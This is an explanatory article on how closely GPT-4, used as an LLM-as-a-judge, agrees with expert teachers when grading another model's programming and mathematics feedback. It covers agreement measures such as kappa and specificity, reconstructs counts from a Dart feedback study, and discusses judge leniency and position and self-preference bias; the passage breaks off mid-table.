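# How closely GPT-4 matches human annotators when it grades another model's feedback in education and law

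## The grading task, the criteria and the measures of agreement

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can both write text and grade it. Researchers call a model used for grading an LLM-as-a-judge, or just a judge. It receives a piece of writing, usually another model's output, and a rubric (a written list of criteria, with the scale for each), and returns a grade. The practice spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly because people who can grade well are slow and expensive. Almost any careful reader can check a judge's grades on everyday questions, but in education and law it takes a teacher to notice that a piece of feedback is wrong, or a lawyer to notice that a legal answer is. The case for using GPT-4 or later models as judges in these fields therefore rests on how closely their grades match a qualified person's, and the answer depends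 a good deal on how one measures the match.

A typical case comes from a beginners' programming course at Aalto University in Finland. Students write short programs in a language called Dart, and software tests them automatically. If a program fails, the student can press a button to ask for help, which in 2022 came from the course staff. In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) took 150 of those requests, ten from each of the 15 exercises that drew the most, and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write the feedback instead. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Dainese and colleagues (2024) then had GPT-4 grade that feedback, working from the same faulty programs. To check GPT-4's grades, the researchers also needed expert labels, which are the grades a qualified human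 annotator gave the same feedback.

### Three ways of grading

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, June 2023) introduced the term LLM-as-a-judge and described three forms of it. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one text on its own. In reference-based grading, it scores one text and is also given a correct answer.

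In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and thirty make 435. The verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict held in only 65% of cases, and in most of the rest it favoured whichever answer came first. They therefore asked for a verdict in both orders and counted a contradiction as a tie. Single-answer grading avoids both problems, but its scores may miss small differences between two texts and may shift if someone changes the judge model.

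A reference answer helps when the text under review can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to 6, and putting a solution it had produced independently into the prompt cut them to 3. Reference-based grading in education and law normally uses a stronger reference than GPT-4's own solution, a correct answer that people wrote or checked.

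Koutcheme and colleagues describe their set-up as single-answer grading, though it is close to reference-based grading because GPT-4's prompt included a model solution to the programming exercise. The prompt did not include an example of good feedback, so GPT-4 had to determine for itself what good advice would be.

The method became popular because of a result on general questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, in categories from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. They gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. On the first turn, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's grades for single answers, converted into pairwise preferences, also agreed with human votes 85% of the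 time. The often repeated claim of "over 80%" agreement with people comes from these figures.

Those figures leave out ties. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A graduate student choosing the more helpful chatbot answer is doing a different task from a teacher looking for a missed bug, so the study showed that GPT-4 could follow ordinary preferences but left open whether it could match expert judgment.

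Zheng and colleagues also looked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, higher than people do. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did. For Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, the gap was about 25 points. Because the differences varied across models and the data were limited, Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. The same bias could affect the programming case, where GPT-4 grades the work of GPT-3.5, a related model.

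### Completeness, perceptivity and selectivity

The criteria in the programming case come from Hellas and colleagues, who assessed every piece of feedback with seven yes-or-no questions. Four were about its form, namely whether it contained superfluous text, code, a full model solution or automated tests. The other three were about its accuracy, and Koutcheme and colleagues kept and named these.

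- **Completeness**: the feedback names every real problem in the student's program.
- **Perceptivity**: the feedback names at least one real problem.
- **Selectivity**: the feedback names no problem that does not exist.

For the last criterion, Hellas and colleagues had asked whether the feedback mentioned any non-existent problem. Koutcheme and colleagues reversed the question so that "yes" is the good answer for every criterion.

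One exercise from the course shows how the criteria work. The student must write a program that asks for a first name and then a last name, and prints a James Bond-style greeting, "My name is Bond, James Bond." The failing program prints "Type in text.", reads a single line, and prints "You typed in" followed by that line. Its first prompt has the wrong wording, it lacks the second prompt, it reads one name instead of two, and it doesn't print the greeting.

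Koutcheme and colleagues print two pieces of feedback on this program, without grades. The one from GPT-3.5 has five steps. The first four are sound: change the first prompt, store the input as a first name, put the second prompt where the "You typed in" line stood, and read a last name. The fifth tells the student to replace a line that prints the Bond greeting with an identical one, but the student never wrote such a line.

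The feedback clearly meets the perceptivity criterion, since it names a real problem. It probably meets the completeness criterion too, because the opening sentence mentions the greeting and the correct line appears in step five, though a strict grader could object that the feedback never tells the student to *add* that line. It should fail on selectivity because it asks the student to fix code that does not exist, but a lenient grader might pass it because a student who follows the steps would still end up with a working program.

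The second piece of feedback comes from Zephyr-7B-β, a small model whose weights anyone can download. It covers the prompts, the two inputs and the greeting, so it is complete and perceptive. But it begins with a suggestion to change `main()` to `void main()` to follow Dart's naming conventions. `void` only declares that the function returns nothing, and Dart runs the program without it, so its absence did not cause the tests to fail. The feedback therefore includes an invented problem and fails on selectivity. A teacher who reads the suggestion as a harmless style tip could still pass the feedback, although the model's instructions excluded comments on style.

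Every program in the sample had at least one real problem, so complete feedback is always perceptive too. Selectivity is a separate criterion, since an empty message would be perfectly selective but useless. Hellas and colleagues give an example of feedback that is perceptive and complete but not selective. A student's loop began one position past the end of a list. GPT-3.5 identified this as the fault, but also advised the student to delete an extra closing brace that was not there, which a beginner may waste time looking for.

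The three questions also require different work from a judge. To confirm perceptivity, GPT-4 needs to recognise one genuine bug in the feedback. To confirm completeness, it has to find all the bugs itself and check the feedback against its own list. To judge selectivity, it must avoid mistaking a nonexistent bug reported by GPT-3.5 for a real one. Koutcheme and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer all three questions in one reply, using only yes or no. They put completeness first because they expected that answer to influence the one on selectivity.

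### The table of judge against expert

With yes-or-no criteria, every comparison between a judge and an expert fits into four cells.

| | Expert: meets the criterion | Expert: does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: meets the criterion** | a (both pass it) | b (false pass) |
| **Judge: does not** | c (false fail) | d (both fail it) |

A false pass is usually the more harmful error in teaching, because it lets misleading feedback reach a student. The total number of texts is N = a + b + c + d.

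Accuracy, also called raw agreement, is the share of texts on which the judge and the expert give the same answer. Precision is the share of texts passed by the judge that the expert also passed. Recall is the share of texts passed by the expert that the judge also passed, and specificity is the share of texts failed by the expert that the judge also failed. F0.5 combines precision and recall into one number and gives precision more weight. Koutcheme and colleagues chose precision and F0.5 as their main measures because both drop when the judge passes more texts that the expert failed.

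Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement, written p_o, and subtracts what chance would produce. The chance term, p_e, is the agreement to expect if judge and expert each kept their own overall rate of yeses but scattered them at random over the texts:

p_e = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

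Suppose a lenient judge passes about 93% of good feedback and half of bad feedback. The table below shows this judge's results on two piles of 100 texts. The cells are a = 56, b = 20, c = 4, d = 20 in the first pile and a = 84, b = 5, c = 6, d = 5 in the second.

| Measure | Formula | 60 good, 40 bad | 90 good, 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (a + d) / N | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Precision | a / (a + b) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
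| Recall | a / (a + c) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Specificity | d / (b + d) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F0.5 | 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R) | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The judge behaves the same way in both columns. Its precision rises from 0.74 to 0.94 only because the second set contains fewer bad texts for it to miss. The judge would look excellent from the right-hand precision alone, but it still misses half of the bad feedback.

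Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to accuracy, precision and F-scores for this reason. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.72 in both columns. Their argument concerns judges used to compare how often two models succeed. If a model's true success rate is x, the judge will report a rate of recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by recall + specificity − 1, which is 0.43 for the lenient judge. That judge would report success rates of 76% and 85% for two feedback writers whose true rates are 60% and 80%.

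Researchers need other measures for grades on a scale. Quadratic weighted kappa works like Cohen's kappa but weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle ordered scales, missing grades and any number of raters. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It does not detect leniency, so a judge that gave every essay two points too many would still have a correlation of 1 with the expert.

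### Why raw agreement misleads

If an expert rates 90 of 100 texts as good and a judge labels all 100 good, they agree 90% of the time. The judge's precision is 0.90, its recall is 1 and its F0.5 is 0.92, even though its labels don't depend on the texts. Kappa is 0, because the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement. If the expert instead rates 50 texts as good and 50 as bad, and the judge gets 45 of each right, raw agreement is again 90%. Chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

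In the programming data, Hellas and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's feedback named at least one real problem in 82% of cases, named all of them in 55%, and invented a problem in 48%. A judge that always answered yes would therefore look strong on perceptivity (naming at least one real problem) and poor on the other two criteria.

Kappa is uninformative about a judge when all the correct labels are the same. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe a clear case in RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The standard loading program always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is "A" on every item and every judge has a kappa of exactly 0. After the researchers shuffled the order, the same 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

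Even in less extreme cases, lopsided data lower kappa, and statisticians have argued for decades over whether they should. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give examples. At 85% agreement, kappa is 0.70 when the cases are evenly mixed but 0.32 when the cells are 80, 10, 5 and 5. In a third table, both raters say yes to 90 texts out of 100 and disagree on the other ten, and kappa is −0.05. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on the automatic extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions, nearly all the grades for the form of the summaries fell in one category. The grades matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet the weighted kappa was −0.11.

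Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because the human-checked samples were lopsided by design, and reports raw agreement with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third, the B-statistic. These are reasonable choices for showing that two careful people mostly agree, but they have a serious drawback for testing a judge, because they can give a high score to one that never identifies a bad text. The judge that always says yes to the 90-and-10 pile scores 0.80 on PABAK, which is twice the raw agreement minus one. By the published formulas, it scores 0.89 on AC1 and 0.90 on the B-statistic. A low kappa may understate agreement on lopsided data, but here it at least signals that the data hold little evidence the judge can recognise a bad text. The safest practice is to print the four cells or, failing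 that, to give specificity next to kappa.

The verbal labels for kappa values are of little help in judging agreement. Many authors use the bands of Landis and Koch, under which 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out. On McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reproduces from work on clinical laboratories, anything from 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak". GPT-4's best kappa on the three programming criteria, 0.48, is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "weak" on McHugh's.

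Ties can distort a comparison even more than chance agreement does. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, on the questions from Zheng and colleagues. Raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. The gap probably arises because their percentage excludes items that people called ties, while their kappa includes them. They attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can't explain it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 even with three equally likely verdicts. The 2023 figures are consistent with the explanation based on ties. If the random-guess rates are used as the chance term, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties gives a kappa of about 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties gives about 0.49.

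### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

GPT-4's kappa of 0.49 is close to the kappa between human voters, whose 63% agreement with ties converts to about 0.45 by the same rough calculation. On these questions, then, GPT-4 matched a human voter about as well as another human did. Requiring a kappa of 0.8 would hold it to a standard that people did not meet among themselves. The natural benchmark for a judge is therefore the agreement between two qualified people who grade the same texts under the same rubric, expressed in the same measure.

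Models have become much better judges, but their scores have barely risen on some tests whose labels record personal preference, partly because people disagree with one another about what they prefer. In the runs by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, had nearly the same kappa on the preference questions, 0.45 and 0.46. On JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers, the same two models scored 0.31 and 0.61, and Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached 0.88.

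A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having better judgment. If nine in ten experts prefer the first answer on every question, two experts drawn at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a random expert 90% of the time. This could explain why GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues took the result as a sign that GPT-4 sided with the majority.

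The choice of human annotators matters just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%. Each added expert makes it easier to agree with at least one, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Panels of several experts allow firmer comparisons, such as the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge matches the rest of a panel as well as one of its members does.

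The programming data include no such measure of agreement between humans. One teacher, who was responsible for the course and had more than ten years' experience of teaching beginners, labelled the students' bugs, and the 2024 comparison took its expert labels from a single human evaluator. Using one annotator keeps the labels consistent, but nobody knows how often a second teacher would have agreed with the first, so GPT-4's 0.48 could be far below the agreement between teachers or fairly close to it.

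Shankar and Bangdiwala treat agreement with a gold standard, a label known to be right, as validity, and agreement between two fallible raters as reliability. Collot and colleagues reject kappa for choosing judges because they consider correction for chance irrelevant once the truth is known. Their argument holds for a mathematics problem with one answer. But whether step five of the Bond feedback amounts to an invented problem is a matter of judgement, and two good teachers might mark it differently.

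An expert label can also be wrong. Koutcheme and colleagues concede that GPT-4 may have been right in some of its disagreements with the original labels. Hellas and colleagues count 123 pieces of feedback that name a real problem, but the 2024 paper reports 127 in what should be the same set of labels. If an expert mislabels one text in ten, a flawless judge will agree with that expert only 90% of the time, and the other 10% will look like the judge's errors. Labeling errors can also raise a judge's measured agreement, when it misses the same bug that the expert missed.

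One way to look for such mistakes is to show the experts the judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues did this when a voter disagreed with GPT-4. People found its judgement reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something and others may have been persuaded by a fluent explanation, but the figures don't show how many did either. A cleaner check would have a second expert grade the disputed texts without knowing which verdict came from the model.

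## The 2024 test on programming feedback already marked by an expert

Koutcheme and colleagues tested GPT-4 against expert labels made a year earlier. Hellas and colleagues had no programmatic access to GPT-4 when they made those labels, so its verdicts cannot have influenced the expert's. Nearly all of GPT-4's errors ran in the same direction, which makes the counts less flattering than the fairly good agreement figures.

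### The programs and the feedback

During 2022 the course's 4,247 students made 120,583 submissions and asked for help 831 times, about once for every 77 failed attempts. In the 150 sampled programs the teacher found 275 problems, an average of 1.8 per program and at most six. Logic errors, such as a wrong condition in an if-statement, appeared in 108 programs, and problems with input or output appeared in 51. Some of the input or output problems were a single wrong character in the printed text, which an automated test rejects but a reader looking for faulty logic can easily miss.

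GPT-3.5 received the exercise text, the student's code and a request for suggestions, phrased as if the student had written it. Although it was instructed not to include a model solution or corrected code, it included code in 99% of its replies and what amounted to a full solution in 65%. Its tone did not indicate its accuracy, since fewer than ten of the 150 replies sounded unsure and Hellas and colleagues found the same confident tone in advice that was completely wrong.

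### The prompt and the order of the questions

Koutcheme and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only yes-or-no replies, which are easy to compare with the teacher's labels. But this format left GPT-4 no room to list the bugs before it graded the feedback.

GPT-4 always judged completeness first, then perceptivity, then selectivity, so that the first answer could help with the last. A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If it has identified every real problem to judge completeness, it should more easily recognise when the feedback describes a problem that does not exist. A fixed order also keeps this effect the same for all 150 texts. But mistakes can carry over too. If GPT-4 overlooks a bug and calls the feedback complete, that "yes" is part of the text on which its selectivity answer depends.

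The wording also makes it hard to tell whether GPT-4 was lenient about feedback or just tended to answer "yes". The selectivity question was reversed for GPT-4, so "yes" was praise on every criterion. If that question had kept its original form, a tendency to answer "yes" would have made GPT-4 look harsh on it, which would have distinguished that tendency from leniency.

### The published agreement figures

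The table gives the results for each criterion. The last column shows the accuracy of a judge that answers yes every time.

| Criterion | Texts the teacher passed (of 150) | Precision | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy of always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Perceptivity | 123 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Selectivity | 78 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

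Perceptivity has the best precision and accuracy but the worst kappa because the teacher passed 123 of the 150 texts on this criterion (last column). A judge that passed every text without reading it would agree with the teacher 123 times. GPT-4 agreed 127 times, four more.

On the other two criteria, GPT-4 did better than a grader that always answers yes. It agreed with the teacher on 31 more texts for completeness and 28 more for selectivity, so it could tell good feedback from bad to some extent.

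### The counts behind the figures

To answer that, we have to reconstruct the four cells of the judge-against-expert table from the paper's totals, which contain some slips. Next to the teacher's totals, the paper prints two columns for the judge's predictions: 113 and 37 for completeness, 127 and 23 for perceptivity, and 106 and 44 for selectivity. A reader would naturally read these as GPT-4's counts of yes and no judgments.

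That reading is impossible for perceptivity. The paper prints 127 and 23 for the teacher as well. If both had passed 127 texts, a precision of 0.84 would mean that they passed 107 of the same texts and disagreed on 40, so accuracy would be 0.73 instead of the stated 0.85. The teacher's passes on the three criteria (82, 127 and 78) also add up to 287, not the 283 that the paper gives.

Both problems disappear under a simpler reading, in which the columns count the texts on which GPT-4 was right and wrong. This reading seems correct because dividing 113, 127 and 106 by 150 gives 0.75, 0.85 and 0.71, exactly the three accuracies. If so, the teacher's 127 is probably a copying error for 123, which Hellas and colleagues reported and which brings the total to 283.

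With the teacher's totals corrected in this way, the following counts reproduce the printed precision, accuracy and kappa for every criterion.

| Criterion | Both pass | False pass | False fail | Both fail | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 78 | 33 | 4 | 35 | 0.51 |
| Perceptivity | 123 | 23 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Selectivity | 73 | 39 | 5 | 33 | 0.46 |

These counts are reconstructed, not published by Koutcheme and colleagues. Because the printed figures are rounded, counts that differ from these by one or two fit about as well for completeness and selectivity, but they change specificity by no more than three points. The natural but probably mistaken reading of the columns also changes little. It gives 79, 34, 3 and 34 for completeness, and 70, 36, 8 and 36 for selectivity, though the selectivity counts give a precision of 0.66 and the paper prints 0.65.

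On either reading, GPT-4 passed about half of the feedback that the teacher had marked as incomplete, and about half of the feedback that invented a problem. On perceptivity, it passed 23 of the 27 texts that the teacher judged to name no real problem. It rarely failed feedback that the teacher had passed. Of their 104 disagreements over the three criteria, 95 were false passes.

The low kappa for perceptivity is therefore not a result of lopsided data making a good judge look bad. PABAK, an alternative to kappa that depends only on raw agreement, would be 0.69 for perceptivity, 0.51 for completeness and 0.41 for selectivity. It would rank GPT-4 highest on perceptivity, the criterion where GPT-4 caught the smallest share of bad feedback.

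The specificity estimates are rough because there were so few bad texts. The usual 95% intervals are 40% to 63% for completeness, 35% to 57% for selectivity and 6% to 32% for perceptivity. The real uncertainty is larger because the texts come in groups of ten from the same exercise and resemble each other. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on two of the 15 exercises, one asking for the difference between two numbers and the other for a function that describes a number as positive, negative or zero. On each, only one of its ten replies was complete and nine invented a problem. If GPT-4 misread one of these exercises, it could have made the same mistake up to nine times.

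GPT-4 agreed with the teacher's completeness grade on 113 texts, an accuracy of 0.75. A judge that ignored the feedback and gave every text on an exercise whichever grade the teacher gave more often there would have agreed on 106, calculated from the breakdown that Hellas and colleagues published. This shows how much the grade depends on the exercise, and it makes GPT-4's accuracy less impressive. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, however, because nobody could apply the rule before the teacher had done the marking.

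### The claim that GPT-4 is "quite reliable"

Koutcheme and colleagues call GPT-4 "quite reliable" as a judge of feedback, but they also noticed that it tends to rate feedback too favourably, and they write that human judgement is "still necessary". The counts support "quite reliable" only for GPT-4's rejections. The teacher agreed with 35 of its 39 judgements that feedback was incomplete, 33 of its 38 judgements that feedback invented a problem, and all four of its rejections on perceptivity.

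GPT-4's approvals are much less reliable. If the course had shown students only the feedback that GPT-4 passed on selectivity, the share with an invented problem would have fallen from 48% to 35%, and students would have missed five good texts. A beginner would still have been sent looking for a bug that isn't there about one time in three. The same filter on completeness would have cut the share of incomplete feedback from 45% to 30%.

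GPT-4's leniency also inflates overall scores. It graded 74% of GPT-3.5's feedback as complete, compared with 55% for the teacher. The figures are 97% and 82% for perceptivity, and 75% and 52% for selectivity. By GPT-4's grades, a quarter of the feedback contains invented problems, while the teacher found them in nearly half. This inflation matters less if a researcher only wants to know which of several models writes better feedback, which is how Koutcheme and colleagues went on to use the judge. Even then, the formula of Collot and colleagues implies that a real difference between two models would appear at slightly under half its true size on completeness and about a seventh on perceptivity, provided the judge treats both models' feedback alike.

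So "still necessary" is the better supported of the two claims. Koutcheme's doctoral thesis, *Towards automated programming feedback with open-weight language models* (2026), which includes the 2024 study, instead presents LLM-as-a-judge as a way to assess how well models give feedback "without requiring human annotation". The judge can run without annotation, but researchers needed the teacher's 150 labels to discover that GPT-4 was accepting half of the incomplete feedback as complete. A researcher who moves to another course or another judge needs some new labels to check for the same problem.

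### Why GPT-4 passed so much bad feedback

Of the several explanations Koutcheme and colleagues offer, the most convincing is that GPT-4 had to find the bugs itself. Its prompt included a model solution but didn't identify the errors in the student's program, which might take a different approach. If GPT-4 misses a bug, it can't tell that the feedback has missed it too, and it will wrongly pass the feedback as complete. Hellas and colleagues mention in passing that when they later tried GPT-4 on help requests, it did somewhat better than GPT-3.5 but had the same kinds of trouble. GPT-4 was therefore judging feedback on a task it could not reliably do itself.

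Missed bugs explain GPT-4's errors on perceptivity less well. To fail a text on this criterion, GPT-4 only had to recognize that none of the problems mentioned in it was real. It passed 23 such texts, so it must have accepted false diagnoses as true.

The code in GPT-3.5's replies may have contributed to this, although that is a guess. Hellas and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often wrote something close to a model solution even when it had not identified the real problem, and that in at least twenty replies the explanation and the code did not match. In one case, a student had to correct the capitalization of `readLineSync`, the Dart command that reads a line of input. GPT-3.5 attributed the error to a stray line break, but spelled the command correctly in its code. The teacher's question was whether the feedback *identifies and mentions* the problem, and this explanation does not. But a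 judge given a model solution could easily pass the whole reply because the code is right.

The second explanation is that GPT-4 was probably trained on less Dart than Python or Java, because Dart is fairly new and has far less published code. *McEval* (2024) tested models on many programming languages, including Dart, and found that most models did best in widely used ones such as Python. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for most of the leniency, since judges have been just as lenient in Python.

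Some of the evidence for that comes from the same group. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) had eight models write feedback on 57 Python programs, each with one known bug. This time the judge described the bug and the fix in its own words before grading. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, reached a kappa of only 0.34 with the human labels over six criteria, and most of the judges again answered yes most of the time. Two of the six criteria concerned clarity, so the figure is only loosely comparable with the ones for Dart. Agreement rose when the judge received a correct description of the bug, which fits the idea that finding the bug is the hard part.

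*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found even more leniency. It had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had each model judge all the feedback. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling each suggestion from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid suggestions but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, caught the most invalid suggestions (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). Because only about 7.5% of the suggestions were invalid, a judge could miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

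By that standard, GPT-4's specificity on Dart is fairly good, at 0.51 for completeness and 0.46 for selectivity. But the two studies differ in important ways. Jain and colleagues counted harmless tips on code quality as valid. Their feedback also came from stronger models than GPT-3.5, and those models' remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot. The models they used as judges are old by now, and current ones may well catch more.

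The third explanation is self-preference, since GPT-4 was grading a related model. The 2024 comparison cannot test for this because it had only one feedback writer. The results of Jain and colleagues suggest that a judge can be lenient without being related to the writer. Their six labelled writers came from five companies, and nearly every judge was lenient over the whole set. GPT-4 may still have been more lenient towards a related model than it would have been towards another company's.

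### The limits of one teacher's labels

The last explanation is that the teacher was sometimes wrong. Hellas and colleagues call their reliance on a single coder "a threat to reliability". Their published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The breakdown by exercise adds up to 125 perceptive replies, 86 complete ones and 71 with an invented problem, while the main results give 123, 82 and 72. These differences are too small to change the overall result, but they show that the expert data cont ​ain errors too.

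The follow-up gives a better idea of how much two experts would differ on such feedback. Koutcheme and colleagues had two expert programmers independently grade 88 pieces of feedback on criteria much like the ones for Dart. The two agreed at a kappa of 0.54, then discussed their differences and divided the remaining texts between them. GPT-4's kappa of 0.48 on completeness is close to that, and its 0.40 on selectivity is not very far below. Both also fall within the 0.3 to 0.6 range that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) quotes for people rating subjective qualities of machine-written text. Measured by kappa alone, GPT-4 might pass for a somewhat weak second marker on two of the three criteria.

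Some graders agree far less than that. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, divided 28 people into groups of four and had each person grade 40 introductory Java assignments. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.2 for correctness and stayed below 0.1 for code elegance, readability and documentation. By a common rule of thumb, even tentative conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.667. The researchers also included one assignment twice. Of the 22 people who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. These people graded whole assignments on a scale, and it is surely easier to agree on whether a text names a particular bug. But the result makes it hard to assume that an experienced teacher would mark 150 pieces of feedback the same way on another day.

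Random mistakes by the teacher could not explain GPT-4's apparent leniency. If GPT-4 had always been right about completeness and the teacher had occasionally slipped, there would be roughly as many disagreements in each direction, because the teacher's marks were split fairly evenly (82 passes and 68 fails). Instead, GPT-4 passed 33 texts that the teacher failed and failed 4 that the teacher passed. Even if the teacher was wrong about half of those 33, GPT-4 would still have passed about three in ten of the texts that really were incomplete. For it to have caught 90% of them, the teacher would have to be wrong about at least 30 of the 33.

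A more serious possibility is that the teacher was consistently strict, because strictness pushes all the disagreements in one direction. Hellas and colleagues counted a problem as mentioned only if the feedback also suggested how to fix it. A judge that gave credit for only pointing to the right line would pass more texts on completeness and perceptivity without being careless. Selectivity can also be marked strictly, as with the fifth step of the Bond feedback.

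Strict marking is a less convincing explanation for the disagreements on perceptivity. Feedback needs to identify only one real problem to pass, and since nearly every reply contained code, few can have failed only because they offered no fix. Some of the 23 disputed texts may be like the `readLineSync` case, where the explanation is wrong but the code is right, and a second teacher might pass those. If most of the 23 are plain misdiagnoses, GPT-4 was approving feedback that would not have helped the student find the bug.

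## Comparisons with teachers and trained raters in mathematics, code reading and essays

The Dart test relied on a single teacher's labels, but other researchers had two or more people grade the same feedback, mostly in mathematics, programming and essay writing. OpenAI's o1 reached a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.41 with trained raters on one task, while GPT-4o's scores on another correlated at 0.775 with those of experienced tutors. Much of the gap between these results comes from how the researchers sampled, scored and averaged, but some comes from a real difference in what the judges could assess.

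### Two annotators and 80 messages about mathematics

The online learning platform Eedi sets multiple-choice mathematics questions for middle-school students, and its teachers have written a short feedback message for every wrong option. In *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024) had two older OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, write more messages for the same wrong answers. GPT-4 then graded the teachers' and the models' messages on five yes-or-no criteria.

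- **Correct**: the message makes no incorrect statement and fits the question and the student's answer.
- **Revealing**: the message does *not* give the answer away. Despite the name, a 1 is the good result.
- **Suggestion**: the message gives advice that would lead the student towards the right answer.
- **Diagnostic**: the message correctly points out the student's error or misconception.
- **Positive**: the message has an encouraging tone.

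Each criterion counts as 1 or 0, and the overall score is

s = y_C × (y_C + y_R + y_S + y_D + y_P) / 5

where the letters stand for the five criteria in order. A correct message starts at 0.2 and gains 0.2 for each further criterion it meets. An incorrect one scores 0, however kind or well aimed it is. This is a sensible rule for teaching, but it makes the score very sensitive to one answer from the judge. A mistake about tone moves the score by 0.2 at most, and a mistake about correctness can move it by 1.

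The prompt gave GPT-4 the question, the right answer, a worked solution and the student's wrong answer, so this was reference-based grading. GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation before each yes or no, which the Dart test did not allow. While developing the prompt, Scarlatos and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better when they asked the first two grading questions in the negative ("Does the feedback make any incorrect statements?") and flipped the answers afterwards.

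To check the grades, the researchers labelled 80 randomly chosen messages themselves and recruited a graduate student with extensive teaching experience to label them too. The annotators didn't see GPT-4's grades or know who had written each message.

| Criterion | Kappa between the two people | GPT-4's accuracy | Precision | Recall | GPT-4's kappa with people (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
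| Correct | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Revealing | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | – |
| Suggestion | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Diagnostic | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Positive | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

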